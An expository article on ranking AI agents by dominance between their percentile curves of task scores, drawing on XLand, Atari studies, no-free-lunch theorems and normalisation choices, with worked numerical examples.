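# Partial orders for comparing agents by their performance distributions

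## What ranking agents means and why one number is not enough

Researchers compare AI systems by giving them the same tasks and ranking them by their scores. An *agent* here is any system that acts on tasks and receives scores for them, such as a program that plays video games or a language model that can browse the web and run code. Most published rankings reduce each agent's scores to a single number, usually the average. A more cautious method keeps all the scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. It places one agent above another only if the first agent's sorted scores are at least as high at every position and higher at one or more, so some pairs of agents stay unranked.

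Suppose two agents, A and B, each translate a letter, add up an invoice and solve a maze, and are scored from 0 to 1 on each task. A scores 0.9 on the letter, 0 on the invoice and 0.9 on the maze. B scores 0.5 on all three. A has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but B's worst score is 0.5 and A's is 0. A user who can spot and redo failed tasks would probably pick A, but one who needs a score of at least 0.5 on every task has to pick B.

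### Percentile curves and dominance

The letter, the invoice and the maze make up a *task set*, meaning the tasks together with the weight that each carries in the comparison (here, equal weights). Two more agents, C and D, take the same three tasks:

| Agent | Letter | Invoice | Maze | Sorted scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
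| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.67 |

An agent's *score distribution* is the share of tasks on which it gets each score, regardless of which tasks those are. Agent A gets 0 on a third of the tasks and 0.9 on the other two thirds. The *percentile curve* gives the same information by sorting the scores from lowest to highest and showing the score at each percentile of tasks. A's curve is at 0 for the bottom third of the percentiles and at 0.9 above that. C's curve has three steps, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

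One agent *dominates* another if its percentile curve is nowhere below the other's and somewhere above it. D dominates C, since their lowest scores are equal and D's middle and top scores are each 0.1 higher. *Task-by-task dominance* is a stricter relation, which requires an agent to score at least as well on every task and better on at least one. C dominates B in this stricter sense. Task-by-task dominance implies dominance, because an agent that is never worse on any task reaches any given score on at least as many tasks as its rival. The reverse fails, since D dominates C but scores lower in the maze. Sorting the scores discards which task each one came from, so D can dominate C and still be the worse choice for somebody who only wants mazes solved.

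A's curve starts below those of B, C and D and ends above all of them. Two agents whose curves cross are *incomparable*, because neither dominates the other. They are not tied, since a tie requires identical curves. An agent that scored 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 on the three tasks would tie with C, because its sorted scores would be the same.

A *total order* ranks every pair of agents, apart from ties. A *partial order* may leave some pairs unranked, but it must be consistent. For example, D dominates C and C dominates B, so D must also dominate B. Dominance ranks these three of the six pairs in the table and leaves A unranked against every other agent. The average gives a total order, with D first, A and C tied, and B last. Whenever dominance ranks a pair, the average ranks it the same way, because a curve that is never lower and somewhere higher has a higher mean. But a higher average does not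 imply dominance, since A has a higher average than B but does not dominate it.

These percentiles are percentiles of tasks, but AI researchers also use percentiles to compare a system with people on a single task. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) calls a system "Competent" at a task if it performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" if it performs at or above the 90th. For writing English, skilled adults are those who are literate and fluent. A percentile on a percentile curve instead locates a task among the agent's own results, so an agent could outperform 90% of skilled adults even on the task at its own 10th percentile.

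### Three aims for a generally capable agent

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team brought dominance over percentile curves into the evaluation of general agents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D environment that generates an enormous variety of worlds and games. The team used the order both to train agents there and to compare them. They wanted agents that were capable across the whole space of tasks. An agent should fail catastrophically on as few tasks as possible and be competent on as many as possible, and broad ability should count for more than narrow skill. A *catastrophic failure* here means scoring zero on a task, and does not imply harm.

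Stooke and colleagues argue that no single number can capture these aims, because the aims do not define a total order. For example, agent B never fails completely and agent A does, which favours B. But if competence means a score of 0.8, A is competent on two tasks and B on none, which favours A. The aims do not specify how many competent performances make up for one complete failure. An evaluator could choose a rate of exchange and get a single number, but the rate would reflect the evaluator's own judgement about what matters, so two evaluators with the same scores could rank A and B in opposite ways.

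Dominance needs no such rate. An agent with more complete failures has a longer stretch of its curve at zero, so it cannot dominate an agent with fewer. A narrow specialist, strong on a few tasks and weak on the rest, has low scores through most of its curve and cannot dominate a broader agent. The broader agent may not dominate the specialist either, since the specialist's best scores can still be higher. (The XLand team dealt with this by comparing curves only up to the median.)

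### The case against the average

The XLand team's first complaint about averages is that the maximum score varies between tasks. An XLand agent collects a point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 steps. Some goals are easy to satisfy for most of an episode, while others may hold only for moments because an opponent interferes. Suppose a perfect player could collect 800 points on one task and 20 on another. An agent that improves from 0 to 20 on the second task gains 20 points. If its score on the first task also drops by 5%, from 800 to 760, it loses 40 points there and its average falls.

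The usual remedy is to divide each task's scores by a reference score for that task, which helps only if the reference is sensible. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made Atari games a standard test for general agents, compared five learning agents on 55 games and scaled their scores by the results of simple baseline players. On Zaxxon, the best baseline scored 2 points and an agent called LSH scored 3,365. That one game made LSH look far superior on the average scaled score. But in game-by-game statistical tests against BASS, another of the five agents, LSH did better on 17 games and worse on 36.

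Even with good scaling, averages hide rare failures, and this is the more serious objection for an agent meant to be general. Suppose one agent scores 0.80 on each of a thousand tasks, while a second scores 0.81 on 990 of them and zero on the other ten. The second agent ranks first with an average of 0.802, which doesn't show its ten complete failures. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) gives the example of someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall score on MMLU, an exam for language models in 57 subjects, and then finds that it is weak at chemistry.

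An average also depends on how often each skill appears among the tasks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that tasks can look different but test the same skill, which favors agents with that skill when scores are averaged. Percentile curves have the same problem, because near-copies of a task affect the curve as well as the mean.

Using the median (the middle score) instead of the mean limits the influence of extreme results like Zaxxon, but it hides failures even more. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. In the table above, A has the highest median of the four agents, 0.9, but fails completely on a third of its tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results on 55 Atari games,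 the ranking of the algorithms depended on which summary number they used.

Average scores and low scores can still rank current agents differently. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 62 investment-research tasks to three agents, including DSH and OpenClaw. When execution efficiency was excluded from the scoring, DSH scored about 3% higher than OpenClaw on average and 10% higher at the median, but lower at the 10th percentile. Their distribution curves therefore cross, so dominance would not rank either agent above the other. This is limited evidence of a real weakness in DSH, though, because the 10th percentile of 62 tasks depends on only about six results.

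The average is still useful. *Position* accepts that mean scores help people find good models, and that picking the model with the best average is reasonable for many purposes. It objects to calling that model superior without saying that it is superior only on average. Someone who knows which tasks an agent will face and in what proportions, and who gains equally from each extra point, has good reason to use the mean over those tasks. The average suited the XLand team badly, largely because they had no such mix of tasks in mind.

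### The case against the worst case

Averages can hide failures, so one could instead rank agents by their lowest score. A respectable argument from game theory supports this. An agent's average over any mix of the tasks cannot be lower than its score on its worst task, so its lowest score is a guaranteed minimum. By this standard, B, C and D tie at 0.5 and A comes last.

The worst score cannot separate agents when some task is impossible. If we add a fourth task that no agent can do, such as opening a file whose password nobody has, to the letter, the invoice and the maze, all four agents have a worst score of 0. They would stay tied even if one of them became perfect at everything else. Stooke and colleagues reject the worst case because, with even one impossible or extremely hard task in the set, it does not show progress and gives a training process nothing to learn from. XLand generates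 its worlds and games, and its task space is so large that it would be surprising if it contained no such tasks.

The impossible task adds a zero to the bottom of each agent's sorted scores, but it does not change the dominance relations. D still dominates C, C still dominates B, and A is still incomparable with all three. The comparison still includes the lowest score but no longer depends on it alone.

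### From statistics and economics to agents

Outside AI, dominance between percentile curves is called first-order stochastic dominance. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, developed a test for whether one distribution lies consistently above another, using only the ranks of the observations. Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared several ways of making "larger" precise for whole distributions. Economists used the idea to compare gambles. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sum. Anyone who prefers more money to less can then choose the dominant gamble, whatever their taste for risk. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces forms of the idea back to 1932 but dates its wide use in economics,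 finance and statistics from 1969–1970.

The economists' interpretation also applies to agents. Two agents are unranked when users who all prefer higher scores can disagree about which agent is better. For example, a user who counts a job as done at a score of 0.4 gets three finished jobs from B and two from A, so they prefer B, while a user who requires 0.8 gets two from A and none from B, so they prefer A. When one agent dominates another, no two such users can disagree in this way.

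Computer scientists adopted the idea piecemeal. *The Arcade Learning Environment* plotted the share of games on which each agent reached a given score, and treated a higher curve as a sign of a generally better agent. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) defined "probabilistic domination" as a higher value at every quantile, but for distributions over repeated runs of an algorithm, not over tasks. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) used dominance to analyse algorithms and gave two advantages of doing so. Dominance covers rare events in the tails of a distribution, and it still holds after any rescaling that keeps values in the same order. For agents, the second advantage requires applying the same rescaling to every task's scores, because rescaling tasks separately can change the order of an agent's scores across tasks.

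In 2021 the XLand team made dominance its definition of a better agent. Agarwal and colleagues, also in 2021, recommended plotting whole score distributions, but found that on benchmarks with many tasks one curve rarely lies entirely above another, so they used summary numbers for finer comparisons. Some later work loosened the order so that it would rank more pairs. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) did this for algorithms that sort data into categories, using partial information about the size of differences in quality. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) ranked language models by how far each one falls short of dominating the rest.

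## Choosing the tasks and putting their scores on one scale

A claim of dominance holds only for a particular task set. In the earlier table, agent D dominates C over the letter, the invoice and the maze. Suppose an evaluator adds a second maze, on which both agents score as they did on the first. D's sorted scores become 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and C's become 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. C now has the higher score at the second position and D at the fourth, so the two are incomparable. If the evaluator drops the invoice from the original three tasks, D's scores are 0.5 and 0.7 and C's are 0.6 and 0.7, so C dominates D.

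Task-by-task dominance is more robust to the choice of weights. C scores at least as well as B on all three tasks, so no weights can put C's curve below B's anywhere. Without task-by-task dominance, some choice of weights always undoes the dominance between two curves. If the dominated agent is better at even one task, the evaluator can give that task more than half of the total weight. Each agent's median score is then its score on that task, so the dominated agent has the higher median.

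There are theorems against two ways of using every possible task to avoid choosing among them: requiring task-by-task dominance over all of them, and giving them all equal weight.

### Every policy is undominated over all computable environments

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies task-by-task dominance over all environments that a computer program can simulate. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. Its value in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it task by task.

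Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans for all computable environments at once, is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

To prove this, suppose a challenger dominates some policy task by task. The two policies must differ somewhere, so there is a shortest history after which they choose different actions. An environment can play back that history's observations and rewards whatever the agent does, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches the original policy's, and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies collect the same rewards up to that action, but the original policy collects more afterwards. The challenger therefore does worse in this environment, so it does not dominate the original policy.

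Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". A buddy environment is computable even if the policy it favours is not, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many states, so the result holds even for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem for any class that contains the computable environments.

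Percentile dominance is easier to achieve than task-by-task dominance, but a percentile curve needs a weight for each task, and infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. A common proposal is to give more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can produce. But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter choose a language that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI's average then falls almost to 0, while policies that start with a different action average almost 1.

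The same device works on percentile curves. Once that environment holds at least half of the weight, AIXI's curve is 0 from the bottom to at least the median, and the curve of a policy that starts differently is 1 from the median up. The other policy therefore dominates AIXI. Swapping the rewards in that environment makes AIXI dominate the other policy.

Buddy environments are contrived, and no sensible benchmark would include one. The theorem is a reason not to demand superiority on every conceivable task. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which treats Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement, gives a more practical reason: a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. Percentile dominance permits some losses of this kind, such as D's lower score in the maze.

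### Over all functions, every search method ties

Equal weights are possible when there are finitely many tasks, but they create a different problem. Suppose three closed boxes each hold a prize or nothing, which gives eight possible fillings. A search method opens two boxes, and its score is the number of prizes it finds. Search 1 opens box 1 and then box 2. Search 2 opens box 3, then box 1 if box 3 held a prize or box 2 if it was empty. In the table, 1 stands for a prize and 0 for an empty box.

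| Boxes 1, 2, 3 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Search 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The methods score differently on four of the eight fillings, but each scores 0 twice, 1 four times and 2 twice, so their percentile curves are identical.

This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which concerns methods that search for good values of an unknown function by trying points one at a time, without repeats, and learning only the value at each. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, state it in a form that applies directly to percentile curves. Across all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, any two search methods get each possible score on the same number of functions, however the values they find are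 scored. Their whole score distributions therefore match, not just their averages. Every pair of methods ties, and none beats random search, as *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out.

The tie depends on the set of functions being *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the values among the points always gives a function in the set. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* adds the condition that all functions in the set are equally likely. The three fillings with exactly two prizes (110, 101 and 011) form such a set, and on them each search scores 2 once and 1 twice. If the prizes always lie in neighbouring boxes, 101 is ruled out. Search 1 then scores 2 on 110 and 1 on 011, while Search 2 scores 1 on both, so Search 1 dominates.

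Igel and Toussaint calculate that 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of fillings of three boxes have this symmetry, and that with ten boxes fewer than one set in 10^300 does. The count alone proves little, since nobody draws a task set at random from all possible sets. Their better argument is that real problems have structure. For example, if neighbouring points never differ by the largest possible amount, the set is not closed, because some shuffle would put the highest and lowest values side by side.

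Comparisons are therefore still worthwhile, but the no-free-lunch theorem shows that one search method can be better than another only for some selection of problems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that preferring one method requires an argument about which problems it will be used on. The theorem covers search methods and not agents in general, but anyone who ranks agents by their percentile curves needs the same kind of argument about the agents' tasks.

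### Duplicated tasks

Even a sensible selection of tasks can accidentally give one skill too much weight, as the second maze did. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that evaluators can usually detect such a bias only afterwards. They studied the problem mainly in game-playing agents, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that it now matters for language models too. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) adds that correlated tasks waste money, since a full evaluation of a language model on a large public benchmark can cost thousands of dollars.

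Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Nash averaging*, which uses an imaginary game between two players. One picks a mix of agents to make the average score as high as possible, and the other picks a mix of tasks to make it as low as possible. When neither player can gain by changing their mix, the second player's mix gives the task weights. Two copies of a task then share the weight of one, so adding copies does not change the agents' weighted average scores.

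Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published results of 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had appeared better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time. This finding is about the choice of games and doesn't show how today's agents compare with people.

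An evaluator could build percentile curves with these weights, but the weights depend on which agents take part, so adding a third agent could change whether the first two are ranked. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also objects that Nash averaging may assess agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves no way to give an important task extra weight. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to prefer other weights. For percentile curves, it seems better to group similar tasks by hand and state the weight of each group, since anyone who disagrees can then change the weights and check whether the dominance still holds.

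### How XLand's test set was sampled

Stooke and colleagues had far too many possible tasks to use them all. A task in XLand combines a world (the terrain and the starting positions of objects and players), a game (one goal for each player) and the *co-players* (the other players in the game). The team wanted a few thousand tasks and worried that arbitrary sampling would miss much of the variety, so they spread the sample over features they considered important.

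To create the worlds, they trained an agent to find an object while continually adding altered versions of earlier worlds. They kept a new world only if the agent scored in at least one of 100 episodes but in fewer than half. The worlds became harder as the agent improved, so they sampled evenly across the process to get a range from simple to complex. They also added worlds with features that rarely arose, such as central islands and narrow passages between areas.

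The team sorted candidate games by how much the players' goals conflict and how evenly the game treats the players. Random sampling almost never produces a game of pure conflict, so they started from random games and edited the goals step by step towards the features they wanted. They gave each category the same number of games, spread evenly over simpler and more complicated goals. They threw out games in which every way of playing is equally good.

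This gave 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The team combined each pair with seven ready-made co-players, including one that never moves and one that acts at random, to make 11,746 test tasks. No test world or test game appeared in training, and the training system also rejected any game that differed from a test game only in its object colours.

A percentile in XLand's results is therefore a percentile of this balanced sample. Random sampling would rarely include games of pure conflict, so doing very badly at them would barely affect an agent's results. In the balanced sample those games form a substantial group, so the same agent's curve stays low over more percentiles. That suits the team's aim of broad ability, but dividing the games into different categories would have given different curves.

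Some of the selected tasks were impossible. A few goals required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which may be impossible unless the opponent cooperates. In one task, a rare fault in the physics simulation put the required object out of reach.

### Pass/fail scores make the order total

The form of the scores matters as well as the choice of tasks. Many benchmarks record only whether an agent passed or failed each task. If an agent passes 70% of the tasks, its curve is 0 up to the 30th percentile and 1 above it. The curve for an agent that passes 60% rises to 1 at the 40th percentile instead. The first curve is higher between the 30th and 40th percentiles and the two are equal everywhere else, so the first agent dominates.

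The same holds for any two pass rates. The agent with the higher pass rate dominates, and agents with equal pass rates have identical curves. Dominance therefore gives a total order, with ties, that matches the ranking by average score, and the curves add no information beyond the pass rates.

Duplicates can also do more harm here, because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent passes only the first of three tasks and another passes only the second and third. The second agent dominates, with two passes out of three. If the benchmark contains three copies of the first task, the first agent passes three tasks out of five and the second passes two, so the first agent dominates instead.

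A single intermediate score makes incomparability possible again. For example, an agent with scores of 0 and 1 is incomparable with an agent that scores 0.5 twice. Some tasks already have graded scores, such as the points in a video game. For others, the evaluator can repeat each task and record the share of successes. Averaging over attempts is normal practice for Atari. Lanctot and colleagues describe an agent's score on a game as its average over thousands of plays.

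Suppose one agent's success rates on four tasks are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another's are 0.5 on all four, so the curves cross. With a single attempt per task, the first agent always passes two tasks, while the second passes anywhere from none to four. If the attempts are independent, the second agent passes more tasks than the first with probability 5/16, fewer with the same probability, and the same number otherwise. Recording one pass or fail per task would hide a real difference in reliability and often produce a ranking that is due to luck.

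### XLand's normaliser

A percentile curve sorts scores from all the tasks into one list, so graded scores need a common scale. The voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues describe don't need one, because they treat each task as a ballot and use only the order in which the agents finish on it. Task-by-task dominance doesn't need one either, because it compares scores only within the same task.

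Ideally, the XLand team (Stooke and colleagues) would have divided each score by a perfect player's score. Nobody knew that score, so they estimated it from the agents they had. They calculated the *normaliser*, the number by which they divided a task's raw scores, separately for each goal.

The calculation starts with the agent's worst case for each goal. This is the lowest average reward across worlds that any co-players can hold the agent to, whatever their own goals are. An agent that collects 300 points beside a passive co-player but only 60 against a determined opponent gets 60. Each goal therefore has one score, and different co-players do not count as extra copies of the task.

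The next quantity is the best worst case that the known agents can achieve, alone or as a mixture. Suppose there are two known agents, P and Q, and two possible co-players, one that tends to block the way and one that tends to steal objects.

| Player | Against the blocker | Against the thief | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| P or Q, chosen by coin toss | 40 | 40 | 40 |

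Either agent alone guarantees only 20 points, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss averages 40 against each co-player. No other mixture guarantees a higher average, because favouring P lowers the result against the thief and favouring Q lowers it against the blocker. The normaliser here is therefore 40, the highest guaranteed average, which game theorists call the *Nash value*.

The normalised score is then the agent's own worst case divided by the normaliser. P and Q each get 20/40 = 0.5. Although they are the best agents known, neither reaches 1, because the normaliser comes from a mixture. There may also be no single agent that reaches 1 on every goal, since different agents may set the normaliser for different goals. If no known agent can score on a goal, the normaliser is 0 and the normalised score is undefined, so an evaluator needs a rule for such goals. The natural rule is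 to give every agent a score of 0 on them.

Finally, the normaliser changes as better agents appear. If a new agent R collects 50 points against both co-players, the normaliser rises to 50, and P's normalised score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 although P plays as before. In XLand, new agents also join the pool of co-players, and a stronger opponent can lower everyone's worst case, so the normaliser can also fall.

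Stooke and colleagues include the current pool of agents in the notation for their order because one agent may dominate another relative to one pool but not another. They used a separate set of validation tasks to guide training, and updated the pool for those tasks after each round. For the test tasks, they kept the co-players and normalisers fixed so that results from different rounds were comparable. With a fixed normaliser, scores can exceed 1, and the final agent's median score on the test tasks was 1.12.

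Other ways of rescaling have different side effects. In their Atari study, Balduzzi and colleagues subtracted the lowest score on each game before dividing, so that all scores lay between 0 and 1. The weakest agent on a game then gets 0 even if it played reasonably well. This rescaling would be a poor choice for percentile curves, where 0 should mean that the agent achieved nothing.

### What rescaling can and cannot change

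The choice of normalisers can decide which agent looks stronger. For example, suppose two new agents, again called A and B, are tested on three tasks. A has raw scores of 4, 4 and 2, and B has 1, 3 and 9. The table shows their sorted scores under three sets of normalisers. The last column compares the curves only up to the median, as the XLand team did, which with three tasks means the two lowest scores.

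| Normalisers | A, sorted | B, sorted | Whole curve | Up to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | incomparable | A dominates |
| 10, 50, 100 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.4 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.1 | incomparable | B dominates |
| 8, 30, 20 | 0.1, 0.133, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.125, 0.45 | A dominates | A dominates |

B's score of 9 on the third task is nearly perfect if the best known score is 10, but poor if it is 100. Switching from the first row's normalisers to the second row's reverses the ranking up to the median. Over the whole curve, neither agent dominates under the first row's normalisers, but A dominates B under the third row's. No set of normalisers makes B dominate A over the whole curve.

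The product of A's raw scores is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, and the product of B's is 1 × 3 × 9 = 27. Dividing each task's scores by that task's normaliser divides both products by the same number, the product of the normalisers, so their ratio stays at 32/27 whatever the normalisers are.

Now suppose that one agent dominates another over the whole curve and that all scores are positive. Each of its sorted scores is at least as high as the rival's score in the same position, and at least one is higher. Multiplying them all together gives the dominant agent the larger product. If some other normalisers reversed the dominance, the rival would have the larger product, which is impossible because the ratio has not changed. Rescaling can thus create or remove a dominance but never reverse it. (With unequal task weights, the argument works if we raise each score to the power of its task's weight before multiplying.)

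If all scores are positive, the tasks have equal weights and the two agents' scores have different products, an evaluator can always choose normalisers that make the agent with the larger product dominate. Call that agent A and the other B. The evaluator arranges the tasks in a circle and chooses normalisers so that A's normalised score on each task is the same multiple of B's normalised score on the next. Multiplying these ratios round the circle determines the multiple. For three tasks it is the cube root of the ratio of A's product to B's, here about 1.06, which puts A's whole curve 6% above B's. Dominance that appears only under unusual normalisers is therefore weak evidence, and the choice of normalisers needs its own justification, such as using a best known score.

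The proof needs both conditions, because a ranking can reverse if either fails. The first two rows of the table show a reversal when the comparison stops at the median. The products then leave out the highest scores, and the normalisers affect which scores those are. A reversal can also happen when some scores are zero. Suppose A scores 0 and 4 on two tasks and B scores 2 and 0. If both normalisers are 10, A's sorted scores are 0 and 0.4 and B's are 0 and 0.2, so A dominates. If the first normaliser is 2 instead, B's become 0 and 1, so B dominates. XLand's comparisons stop at the median and include tasks on which agents score zero, so changing the normalisers there can reverse a ranking.

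## Building the percentile curves and checking for dominance

An evaluator who has chosen the tasks and their normalisers can compare two agents in five steps:

1. Run both agents on every task and record their scores, averaging over attempts if there are several.
2. Divide each score by the task's normaliser.
3. Sort each agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest.
4. Read off each agent's score at each percentile.
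5. Check at every percentile which agent has the higher score.

The fourth step uses the convention that the kth percentile is the lowest score with at least k% of the tasks at or below it, and the 0th percentile is the lowest score. With ten equally weighted tasks, the 10th percentile is the lowest score, the 20th is the second-lowest and the 50th is the fifth-lowest. If the weights are unequal, the evaluator adds them up from the lowest-scoring task and takes the score of the task where the total reaches k%.

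Statistical software often interpolates between neighbouring scores instead, which puts the median of ten scores halfway between the fifth and the sixth. This can change the result when a comparison stops at the median. Suppose one agent scores 0.2 on all ten tasks, and another scores 0.1 on five tasks and 0.9 on the other five. If the median is the fifth-lowest score, the first agent dominates up to the median. With interpolation, the second agent's median is 0.5, so the two are incomparable.

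### XLand's 51 numbers

Stooke and colleagues describe each XLand agent by 51 numbers, its normalised scores at the 0th, 1st, 2nd and every further whole percentile up to the 50th. If perc(A)[k] is agent A's score at the kth percentile, their two relations are:

- A ⪰ B if perc(A)[k] ≥ perc(B)[k] for every k from 0 to 50.
- A ≻ B if A ⪰ B and perc(A)[k] > perc(B)[k] for at least one k.

The second relation is dominance, and the first, ⪰, is weaker because it also holds between tied agents. Any two agents A and B therefore have one of four outcomes: A dominates B, B dominates A, they tie because ⪰ holds in both directions, or they are incomparable because it holds in neither. Montes, Miranda and Montes define these outcomes for probability distributions in general in *Stochastic dominance with imprecise information*. Strictly speaking, the partial order is over curves, not agents, because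 two different items cannot tie in a partial order. Agents with the same curve share one place in it.

Dominance requires a higher score at only one percentile. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* uses a stricter rule, which requires a higher score at every percentile. Under that rule, if two agents each fail completely on some task, neither can dominate the other, because both have a 0th percentile of 0. No agent in XLand could then dominate another, because every agent scores zero on the impossible tasks.

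Whole percentiles skip most of the scores in a large task set. With 1,000 tasks, the comparison uses the lowest score, the 10th-lowest, the 20th-lowest and so on. Suppose one agent fails completely on nine tasks and another fails on only one. Both have a lowest score of 0, and if their other scores are alike, the 51 numbers can be identical. An evaluator who cares about such rare failures should compare the sorted scores at every position, which takes almost no extra computing time.

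Of the 51 numbers, the 0th percentile is the agent's score on its worst task, and the 50th is its median score. The point where the curve rises above zero gives the agent's *participation*, the share of tasks on which it scores above zero. If k is the first percentile with a positive score, the agent scores above zero on at least (100 − k)% of the tasks.

The final XLand agent had a participation of 95%, a score of 0.82 at the 10th percentile and a median of 1.12. Its curve is therefore at zero for roughly the bottom 5 percentiles and then rises steeply. The agent got at least 82% of the reference score on about nine tasks in ten. All the tasks on which it scored zero were impossible.

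### Four agents and six comparisons

Four invented agents take the same ten tasks:

| Agent | Normalised scores, sorted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Failing | 0, 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.70 |
| Narrow | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Shallow | 0.3 on all ten tasks | 0.30 |

Steady is decent at all ten tasks. Failing is better than Steady at most tasks but fails completely on two. Narrow is perfect on four tasks and useless on six, and Shallow is equally weak on all ten. The next table compares the sorted scores of each pair of agents, position by position, starting from the lowest.

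| Pair | First agent higher | Second agent higher | Full range | Up to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, Failing | 1–2 | 3–10 | incomparable | incomparable |
| Steady, Narrow | 1–6 | 7–10 | incomparable | Steady dominates |
| Steady, Shallow | 1–10 | none | Steady dominates | Steady dominates |
| Failing, Narrow | 3–6 | 7–8 | incomparable | Failing dominates |
| Failing, Shallow | 3–10 | 1–2 | incomparable | incomparable |
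| Narrow, Shallow | 7–10 | 1–6 | incomparable | Shallow dominates |

Over the full range, dominance ranks only one of the six pairs of agents. The average ranks all four, with Failing first, then Steady, Narrow and Shallow.

An evaluator can often identify incomparable agents without comparing their full curves. A dominant agent must have a higher average than its rival, and its lowest and highest scores must be at least as high. Failing has a higher average than Steady but a lower minimum, so neither can dominate the other. These checks can't rule out Failing dominating Narrow, because Failing has the higher average and both agents have a lowest score of 0 and a highest score of 1. Failing would dominate Narrow if it scored 1 instead of 0.9 at positions 7 and 8.

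An evaluator cannot treat incomparable agents as roughly equal and group them into a single rank. Steady is incomparable with Failing, and Failing is incomparable with Shallow, but Steady dominates Shallow. If the first two pairs were tied instead, Steady and Shallow would have to be tied as well.

A *Hasse diagram* is the usual way to draw a partial order. Each agent is a dot, and a line runs down from one agent to another that it dominates, unless a downward path through other agents already connects them. Over the full range, the diagram has a single line, from Steady down to Shallow. Height only matters between agents connected by a downward path, so Failing and Narrow, which have no lines, can go anywhere on the page.

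Real comparisons can be just as sparse. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* tested eleven algorithms for learning to play two-player games. It defines dominance over repeated runs, but its experiment played each match only once, across 600 games, so the distributions were over games. For most pairs of algorithms against most opponents, neither dominated the other. No algorithm dominated all the others against any opponent.

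### Why XLand's comparison stops at the median

The *median cut-off* compares curves only from the 0th to the 50th percentile. Under this rule, dominance ranks four of the six pairs. The three new rankings put Narrow below each of the other agents. In the Hasse diagram, Narrow is now at the bottom, with lines up to Shallow and Failing. Steady is above Shallow and has no direct line to Narrow because the path through Shallow already connects them. No agent dominates Steady or Failing.

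Stooke and colleagues chose the cut-off partly so that an agent that is expert on fewer than half of the games and scores nothing on the rest would rank below an agent of broader ability. Over the full range, an agent can dominate Narrow only if it also has perfect scores on at least four tasks, but the cut-off ignores Narrow's four perfect scores. It also shortens each agent's description, which the team wanted because a full distribution over a large task space is unwieldy.

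The drawback is that the comparison leaves out an agent's performance on its best tasks. Narrow's curve is zero up to the median, so Narrow ties with an agent that scores zero on all ten tasks. If Narrow learned to do one more task perfectly, it would still have five zeros and tie with its earlier self, so an evaluator who tracked progress with this order alone would miss the improvement.

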